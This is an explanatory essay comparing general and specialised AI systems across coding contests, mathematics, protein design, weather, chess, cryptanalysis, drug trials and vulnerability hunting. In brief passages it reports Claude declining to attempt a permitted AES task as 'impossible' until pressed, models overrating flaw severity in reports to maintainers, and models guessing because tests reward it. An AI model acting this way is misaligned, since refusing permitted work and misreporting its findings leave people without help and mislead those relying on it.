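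Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings. If one competitor's rating is d points above another's, the probability of finishing ahead is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The specialised system would beat plain o1 about 96% of the time, and o3 would beat the specialised system about 95% of the time. Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, slightly more than the gap between the specialised system and o3. Only 134 of those points came from extra training, and most of the gain came from choosing among candidate programs.

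The comparison was uneven because o3 was newer and had much more reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report how much of that training was on programming. OpenAI also never tested o3 with the hand-made strategy, which might have raised its score further.

By the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI had stopped building a special model for the contest. It entered a group of general reasoning models with a simple method for choosing which programs to submit, and they placed sixth against 330 human contestants. Other teams still specialise. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and a procedure designed for the 2026 contest, with curated problems, artificial training examples and repeated correction of each program. The team chose its adaptations by testing them on the 2025 problems, so the 2026 results are a fairer test of them.

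### The Mathematical Olympiad

Specialised systems led in mathematics until 2024. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published that January, combined a language model with a program that derives every consequence of the known facts about a diagram. When the program could not find a proof, the language model suggested adding a point or a line, and the program tried again. The language model had trained on 100 million artificial theorems and proofs. The system solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, about as many as an average gold medallist.

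AlphaProof covered more of mathematics. It wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them, much as AlphaZero had learned chess.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

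A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six new problems within the students' time limit. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in English. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI said its model relied on advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning, not on methods specific to the contest. DeepMind used a version of Gemini, a general model, but gave it extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and hints on how to approach Olympiad questions.

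A specialised system did equally well on the same problems that month. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, solved five of the six, though Harmonic announced this after the contest.

### Research mathematics in 2026

AI went from solving contest problems to settling famous open questions within a year. The first was the unit distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. Most experts believed a carefully scaled square grid was close to the best arrangement. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with far more such pairs.

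OpenAI said this was a general-purpose reasoning model. It hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics, designed software to guide its search for proofs or aimed it at this problem in particular. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a language model trained for general reasoning.

In August OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. All ten came from an internal version of Astra, which the company was preparing as its next major model. Astra is a general product, but it is unclear from that how much of its training was mathematical. The computation for all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000.

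In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* showed that, under the standard equations for fluid motion, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. A newer internal model produced the proof, running as about 10,000 agents that exchanged 2.7 million messages over roughly four days. OpenAI reported that this model performed exceptionally well on its benchmarks, "including mathematics", which suggests that it is a general model. OpenAI did not disclose whether the model had special mathematical training.

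The same uncertainty applies to the hundreds of results that followed on October 6. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an "internal frontier model" and links those words to the Navier–Stokes announcement. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists other results, including faster matrix multiplication and a proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour.

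According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which produced results on 372. About 234 of these (63%) were full solutions, and another 27% covered special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems, which is impressive for questions that professional mathematicians had left open. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how much the instructions helped with the rest.

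Anthropic's models were making discoveries too. On October 5, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). One of the problems, 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Most researchers thought the time needed had to grow essentially with the square of the list's length, n. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps, which saves about 1% for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, but is enough to disprove the assumption. The other result reduces the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers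 simplified and strengthened. It's unclear from the note whether this was a general model or one prepared for mathematics.

The most famous problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which, if true, gives the best possible limit on the error in estimating how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of a certain function lie where they should if the hypothesis is true, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

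On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore came from a specialist working with a model from a general family.

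On December 4 OpenAI settled the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture using a model it didn't name. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the computer-checked proof differs from the one in the lead paper, so the model found more than one way to tell the spheres apart.

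| Date | Result | What the developer disclosed about the system |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad silver | Built for mathematics |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold (OpenAI) | General methods |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold (Google DeepMind) | General model with extra mathematical training and hints |
| May 2026 | Unit distance problem | General, not trained specifically for mathematics |
| August 2026 | Ten research results | Early version of a general product |
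| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Internal model, mathematical training undisclosed |
| October 2026 | Unique Games Conjecture | Internal model, mathematical training undisclosed |
| October 2026 | 3SUM and shortest paths (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) | Internal Anthropic model, type unclear |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, guided by a mathematician; extra training unclear |
| December 2026 | Exotic spheres | Unnamed internal model, type unclear |

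### Breadth, scale and hidden specialisation

In programming, the specialised system beat the general model it came from and then lost to a newer general model. The same happened to HuatuoGPT-o1 in medicine. Specialisation can be valuable for a while, but the developer may have to repeat it with each new generation of general models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost. Fine-tuning a small model is cheap, but BloombergGPT was a large project, and GPT-4 had overtaken it on some tasks before Bloomberg announced it.

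But general models could do better for reasons that have little to do with breadth. The largest companies spend most of their money on general models, so these models are usually bigger. Their training data may also include more material on a specialised model's subject than the specialised model was trained on. A training set of 10 trillion tokens has as much financial text as Bloomberg's collection if only 3.6% of it is about finance.

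A general model may also have had a lot of specialised training. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics problems alone made a general model much better at mathematics. If a company does this for mathematics, programming and medicine, the resulting model is general, but its success in mathematics may come mostly from the mathematics training. The strongest evidence against this explanation is OpenAI's statement that its model for the unit distance problem wasn't trained "specifically" for mathematics. But such a model could have been trained on millions of mathematics problems along with everything else.

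To find out whether breadth caused the success, a company would have to train a second model with the same amount of computation and on the same mathematics, but without the law, medicine and poetry. That would be very expensive, and a company that wants to sell a general product has little commercial reason to do it.

The unit distance proof solved a problem in geometry with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. AlphaGeometry could not have found it, because its formal language could not express those ideas. This is good evidence that breadth within mathematics is useful, but a system trained only on mathematics could also have that breadth.

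Some skills from outside mathematics clearly helped too. AlphaProof needed people to translate the Olympiad problems, while the models of 2025 could read them. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem searched a stored copy of the internet, ran programs and sent one another messages. Reading, programming and communicating are useful in almost every field, so a specialist in mathematics would also need them. There is no comparable evidence that the models needed to know law or poetry.

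## Do general or specialised models do better at proteins, weather and board games?

Medicine, finance, programming and mathematics have a huge written record for general models to learn from, but most of the useful data on proteins, weather and board games consists of atomic coordinates, measurements and lists of moves. We would expect a model trained mainly on text to do worse in these fields, and specialised systems dominated all three before anyone tried general models on them.

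### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and others at DeepMind described in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids:

1. It searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. Two positions that tend to change together probably touch. If species with a bulkier amino acid at position 12 usually have a smaller one at position 80, the second change may be making room for the first.
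2. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises the entries until they fit together. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart.
3. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, and moves and turns the pieces to match the table.
4. It feeds the result back in and repeats the process a few times.

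In a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published, AlphaFold's typical error along the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, later released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

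AlphaFold's search for related sequences and its geometry were specific to proteins, as were the roughly 170,000 known structures it learned from. But it also used attention, a way of deciding which entries should influence which others, which is the basis of language models too. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped much of the geometry, relied less on related sequences and could also handle DNA and drug molecules. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this trend to continue, though they still favour systems that concentrate on proteins.

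### The leading protein systems

AlphaFold now has strong rivals. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested several predictors on 3,532 artificial proteins, 391 of which stick to their intended targets. The predictors had to rank these "binders" above the rest, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55. ESMFold2-Fast, which doesn't need related sequences, scored 0.62, and a combination of three newer predictors scored 0.66.

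Binders are a common starting point for drugs, and several specialised systems now design them, though none leads on every target. *TorchCraft* (2026) describes one that runs a structure predictor in reverse. *Latent-X* (2025) reports a higher success rate under identical conditions than two older systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo and RFdiffusion from Baker's laboratory. In *ProteoCraft* (2026), the researchers managed to produce nine antibody-like designs for one target, and four of them bound to it.

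### Proteins designed by GPT-6

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one case, the model first proposed how its designed protein might touch an immune receptor called IL-7Rα. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that contact, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

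A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs for five targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

GPT-6.2 supplied only the three-dimensional shapes in this experiment, a job that used to need a specialised generator. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids, and two specialised predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped choose which designs to make. The 10.9% result depends on all four models, so it supports neither side outright. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, OpenAI would have to put shapes from another source through the same later steps.

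In a second experiment, the GPT models wrote new amino-acid sequences for known structures. About 85% of the designs for one target bound to it, as did 62% of those for another. This task is easier because the model starts from a shape that already works.

The usual comparison is with RFdiffusion, which had a 19% success rate when it came out in 2023. But that figure covers five targets, only three of which were among OpenAI's. On those three, RFdiffusion averaged 10%. *PXDesign* (2025), about a system from ByteDance, collects results for four of OpenAI's five targets. The table shows the percentage of tested designs that bound to their target. The GPT-6.2 figures assume that OpenAI divided its 322 designs evenly among the targets.

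| Target | GPT-6.2 with specialised help | RFdiffusion | AlphaProteo | PXDesign | Chai-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 73 | 70 |
| IL-7Rα | 5 | 17 | 25 | 40 | 80 |
| VEGF-A | 12 | – | 21 | 47 | – |
| TrkA | 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | – |

GPT-6.2 was not far behind the older specialised systems on some targets, but the best systems of 2025 did several times better. This gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because laboratories use different tests for binding and PXDesign's figures come from only 10 to 17 designs per target. GPT-6.2's rate is respectable by ordinary standards, since eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives 10% to 15% as the typical rate for an industry campaign.

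All five targets are well known. *SeedProteo* (2025) lists them in a standard set of ten that AlphaProteo's developers had used, so a general model may have read about how to bind them.

OpenAI also ran many tests by computer alone. Some of the scores below come from the Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised system |
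|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Build a protein with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Place a small molecule on a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a protein's shape from its sequence (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The 43.7% came from an unreleased model, and GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The third comparison favours OpenAI, because DiffDock-L isn't the strongest specialist. AlphaFold 3 scored about 76% on a version of the same test in 2024, according to its developers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the public structures.

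The last row shows results on the task AlphaFold was built for. A score above about 0.5 usually means a prediction has the right overall fold. OpenAI's best model scored below that, so it typically got even the overall fold wrong.

### Weather forecasts

Weather centres traditionally divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the physics of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change. A learned model replaces most of those equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which Remi Lam and others described in 2023, repeats a single step:

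weather in six hours = weather now + f(weather now, weather six hours ago)

Here f is a network with about 37 million parameters. Applying f forty times produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. Lam's team compared GraphCast with the main physical forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a certain height three days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces a range of possible forecasts, beat the Centre's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures in 2024.

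GraphCast and GenCast only forecast weather. Microsoft's Aurora is broader. Cristian Bodnar and others trained it on more than a million hours of varied data about the Earth, including past weather, old forecasts and climate simulations, and then fine-tuned it for several jobs. Their 2025 study compared the results with physical forecasts:

| Job | Measures on which Aurora did at least as well |
|---|---|
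| Air pollution, five days ahead | 74% |
| Ocean waves, ten days ahead | 86% |
| Detailed weather, ten days ahead | 92% |
| Paths of tropical cyclones, five days ahead | 100% |

Each job took a small team four to eight weeks, compared with years for a typical physical model. The Toyota robots had also done best with broad training followed by fine-tuning.

In an early version of the study, Aurora did at least as well as GraphCast on 94% of measures. But Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast, so its size may explain some of the difference. Percentages like these also count a tiny improvement the same as a large one. Weather-only models have kept improving. Google reported in November 2025 that WeatherNext 2 beat the company's previous weather model on 99.9% of measures.

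Aurora is general only within Earth science, so it is good evidence for training on related subjects but not for training on everything. Learned forecasts also still depend on physics, because their training data and starting conditions both come from combining observations with a physical model.

### Chess and Go

The strongest chess players are among the narrowest AI systems. Stockfish, a chess engine, examines tens of millions of positions a second and evaluates them with a small neural network. Its rating is above 3,600 on computer rating lists, while Magnus Carlsen's is about 2,840. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but if they were, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 80 games against Stockfish.

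In 2017 David Silver and others gave AlphaZero only the rules, and it reached this level by playing itself. For each position, its network estimates how good each move is and who will win. A search uses those estimates to explore the most promising lines and choose a move. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce its error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

The result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and v is the result the network predicted. For each move a, π(a) is the share of the search spent on it, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's parameters small.) If the network predicted 0.2 and went on to win, the first part of the error is 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares from the search, so reducing it gives the next search better starting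 guesses.

After nine hours of training on thousands of chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against the version of Stockfish current at the time. It won 155, drew 839 and lost 6, a lead of about 52 rating points. It examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

The versions of AlphaZero for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi can't play each other's games, because each network's outputs represent only moves in its own game. The chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each way of moving a piece from each square. The Go network has 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

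Language models are much broader than chess engines but much weaker at chess. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models in August 2025, and Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, which would put it about 2,400 points below Stockfish. General models have improved so much since then that this rating is out of date.

The design of language models doesn't prevent them from playing board games well. Anian Ruoss and others reported in 2024 that they had trained a transformer on 10 million chess games, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions. Without any search, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than official ones. John Schultz and others then trained one model on chess, a chess variant, Connect Four and Hex. With search, it played chess at grandmaster level, so one network can learn several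 games well.

### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry, and use AlphaFold as their main example. Nobody has tested one model on both tasks. The closest evidence is from protein folding alone, where a general model scored 0.38 against ESMFold2's 0.93.

But OpenAI's model may have lost because it had little practice at predicting shapes, rather than because it was broad. As in mathematics, nobody has compared a broad and a narrow model trained on the same material.

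The protein design results are weak evidence against the claim. OpenAI's unreleased model beat RFdiffusion at building proteins around a fragment, but RFdiffusion was three years old.

If breadth isn't the main problem, the specialists' lead could come from their architecture, their data or their cost. In 2020, AlphaFold's rivals could learn from the same public protein structures but did much worse, so its architecture mattered a great deal. Architecture seems to matter less now. PXDesign's generator leaves out the slow step that checks distances three at a time, so it runs several times faster on long proteins.

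Training data looks more important than a model's basic design. Ruoss's chess player has the same basic design as a language model but learned from chess positions. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a similar case, GPT-4b micro, a GPT model that OpenAI trained on protein data. It improved predictably as OpenAI increased its size and data, though the company warned that computer tests of protein models are often a poor guide to their practical value.

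This suggests that a general model could catch up if its developers added enough of the right data. It might still be the wrong tool, because specialised systems are so cheap to run. Stockfish, for example, runs on a phone. If a general model could predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold but cost a dollar per prediction, a database of 200 million would cost $200 million.

### General models with specialised tools

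A general model that can run programs doesn't have to beat the specialist. It can download Stockfish and play the engine's moves.

Shanehsazzadeh tried the equivalent with proteins. Two of Anthropic's general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, chose a binding site on each target, installed specialised design tools, ran them and ranked the results. Laboratories tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets, and 354 (27%) bound their target. Of the designs the models ranked first, 49% bound. The overall rate was 60% for VEGF-A and 54% for IL-7Rα, far above GPT-6.2's rates.

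The comparison with GPT-6.2 is informative because both projects used SolubleMPNN for most or all of the amino-acid sequences and ESMFold2 to help select designs. The main difference was that Claude got its shapes from specialised generators, including RFdiffusion3 and PXDesign. But Claude also improved most designs in further rounds and could spend up to $10,000 on computing for a single target, so the generators may not explain the whole gap.

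The specialised tools don't fully explain Claude's results either. In an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1, 9 of 245 designs succeeded, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. But Claude could read the competition's results, and Anthropic didn't run a matching campaign with human experts. Claude's instructions were also about 16,000 words long, and a third of that was scientific guidance. Like the builders of expert systems, Anthropic's researchers wrote down what a specialist knows, but in ordinary English instead of rules.

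*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI agent directed a protein model in plain language. Nine of the 89 designs tested bound a target that none of the 30 designs in an earlier project had bound. If the earlier designs had been equally likely to bind, the chance of all 30 failing would have been about 4%.

A general model can also inherit a specialist's mistakes. None of Claude's 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it. The specialised predictors had given those designs a typical score of about 0.7, almost the same as the 0.72 for the VEGF-A designs, so Claude had little warning that the MBP designs would fail.

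## Is general ability enough to solve important problems?

Only a laboratory test showed that Claude's designs for MBP had failed. A better model might have produced better designs, but someone would still have had to make the proteins and test them.

Reasoning can work out what follows from existing evidence, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made or make a patient's lungs respond to a drug sooner. Even a correct answer may be of little use if it depends on know-how that nobody has written down, if users can't tell it from a guess, or if nobody acts on it. These limits matter much more for some problems than for others.

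### A broken signature scheme

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method of signing digital messages so recipients can check who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that even a quantum computer couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

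HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker sees a disguised description of a lattice and has to work out how it lines up with the original. Earlier research had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack. It left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and Claude found one.

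The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but restoring their intended strength would mean doubling the size of the keys, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

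General ability was nearly enough here because Claude could get everything it needed on a computer, including the published research, mathematical software and a quick way to test the answer. Anyone can create a HAWK-256 key and see whether the attack recovers it. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 had the same advantage. It also helped that nobody was using HAWK yet, because replacing it would have taken much longer if banks and web browsers had relied on it.

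Anthropic published another of Claude's results the same day, and this one was harder to check. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, scrambles each message in ten or more rounds, and researchers study it by attacking versions with fewer. Claude made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack requires the target to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can test it by running it. Claude found the method in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker.

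### A drug that needs patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to choose both the protein to block and the molecule to block it with. In an early trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. In September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

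A more intelligent model would still need clinical trials, because the evidence they produce doesn't exist yet. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 50 people has only a 5% chance of including even one case, and it takes about 3,000 people to raise the chance to 95%. If the reaction usually appears after a year, the trial also has to last at least that long.

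A standard formula for speeding up part of a job shows how much this limits the benefit of faster thinking:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s / k]

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent on thinking. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, four to find the molecule and eight to test it. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, the whole project takes about eight years, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI found the molecule instantly, the tests would still take eight years.

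The formula leaves out the possibility that better thinking produces better drugs. If one candidate in ten passes its trials, a company has to test ten, on average, to get one success, but only five if AI doubles the success rate. This could be worth more than the four years saved, although it doesn't shorten any single trial.

Predictions may eventually replace some tests, as AlphaFold's have replaced some laboratory work on protein shapes. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. DENDRAL also sometimes needed a measurement from a second instrument.

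### Software flaws and the people who fix them

Finding a flaw in a program is mostly a matter of thought, and AI models have become very good at it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. The company also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) published these totals for the open-source work on November 2:

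| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent most of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because they had asked for everything.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's higher count of 629 fixed flaws includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not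 the ledger marks it as fixed. It also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to understand each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Users then have to install the fix. Companies with paid staff can move faster. Anthropic reported that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

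The models' mistakes also cause some of the delay. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic because they didn't describe security flaws. They confirmed six as minor flaws and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers can't use Claude's ratings to decide what to fix first.

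More careful reports seem to help. KIberblick's publisher runs its own, much smaller search, and it checks every flaw and prepares reproducible evidence before contacting the maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. A better model could do more of this checking and write more of the fixes. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic tool that already suggests a fix for each flaw, though a person has to approve it. Whether to drop that approval depends on how reliable the model is.

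### Guessing

A model that knows a great deal may still not recognise when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking factual questions on many subjects and calculating:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only one other model answered more questions correctly. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave a rate of 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

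Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 59% of the rest wrongly, and leaves the others unanswered. It gives about 24 wrong answers, so about 72% of its answers are right. A second model answers only 50 questions correctly but answers just 4% of the rest wrongly. It gives two wrong answers, so about 96% of its answers are right. The first model gives more right answers, but somebody who can't check them may be better off with the second.

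Broad knowledge doesn't prevent guessing, because knowing an answer and judging whether you know it are separate skills. A model trained on thousands of biographies can name a plausible birthplace for an obscure botanist, even if its training data included nothing about that botanist. Broader knowledge lets a model make plausible guesses about more subjects.

Training can make this worse. Adam Kalai and others argued in 2025 that language models guess partly because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive whenever:

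p > c / (1 + c)

If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, a model can expect a higher score from guessing than from admitting ignorance, even when the guess has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Some tests now penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes one such test in its overall index, basing a third of the test's weight on avoiding guesses and the rest on knowing the answers.

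Generality doesn't make guessing unavoidable, though. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart on that index in late October, but their guessing rates were 11% and 50%. Specialised systems can have the same fault, as in the hypothetical case of a skin-disease program that diagnoses a rusty car with measles.

Models can also underestimate what they can do. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, it said this was impossible, and a researcher had to keep pressing it to try. In the work on HAWK, one copy of Claude dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable before another copy made it work.

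Mistakes like these matter less when answers are easy to check, as when a computer can check a proof. A doctor who asks for the dose of an unfamiliar drug needs the first answer to be right, or at least needs to know it might be wrong.

### The "last invention"

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The economist Carl Benedikt Frey disagrees in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, even assuming that future AI will produce genuinely new ideas.

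Frey compares innovation to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had excellent engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Suppose an invention has to get through five stages, from research to mass production, and has an 80% chance at each. Its overall chance of success is 33%. Perfect research would raise this only to 41%, because the chance at each of the other four stages would still be 80%.

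This is a good argument against expecting intelligence alone to bring rapid progress in everything, but a weaker one against Good, whose claim was about who would have to do the inventing. If machines designed the drugs, ran the trials and built the factories, progress might still take years, but people wouldn't need to invent anything.

Frey's second argument is closer to Good's claim. He argues that AGI would make people unnecessary only if it outperformed people using AGI, and that people and AGI may have different blind spots. His example is Go, where researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions. But the researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for weaknesses, and the amateur learned the method from that program. The example shows that superhuman systems can have serious blind spots,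 but not that people are needed to find them.

His best argument is that published documents leave out important know-how. Delegations from Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and elsewhere travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn enough from blueprints. The factories worked largely because of the order of the tasks, the tools and the way workers dealt with daily problems. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for the same reason. An AI system trained on every published document would have missed this knowledge too.

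A company could try to use cameras, microphones and sensors to record what its workers know. Frey replies that workers may not share what they know if their employer is watching, that European privacy law would restrict this much surveillance, and that some know-how and judgment may be impossible to record.

The strongest reply to Frey is that a general system wouldn't have to copy anyone's know-how. Toyota's staff developed their methods without a manual, by trying things and noticing what went wrong, and a sufficiently general system could do the same. It could run experiments, build the tools it lacked and train a specialised model on the results. General models have begun to do parts of this. Claude has run specialised protein-design tools, and Artificial Analysis found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic could do most of the basic tasks in its first robotics test.

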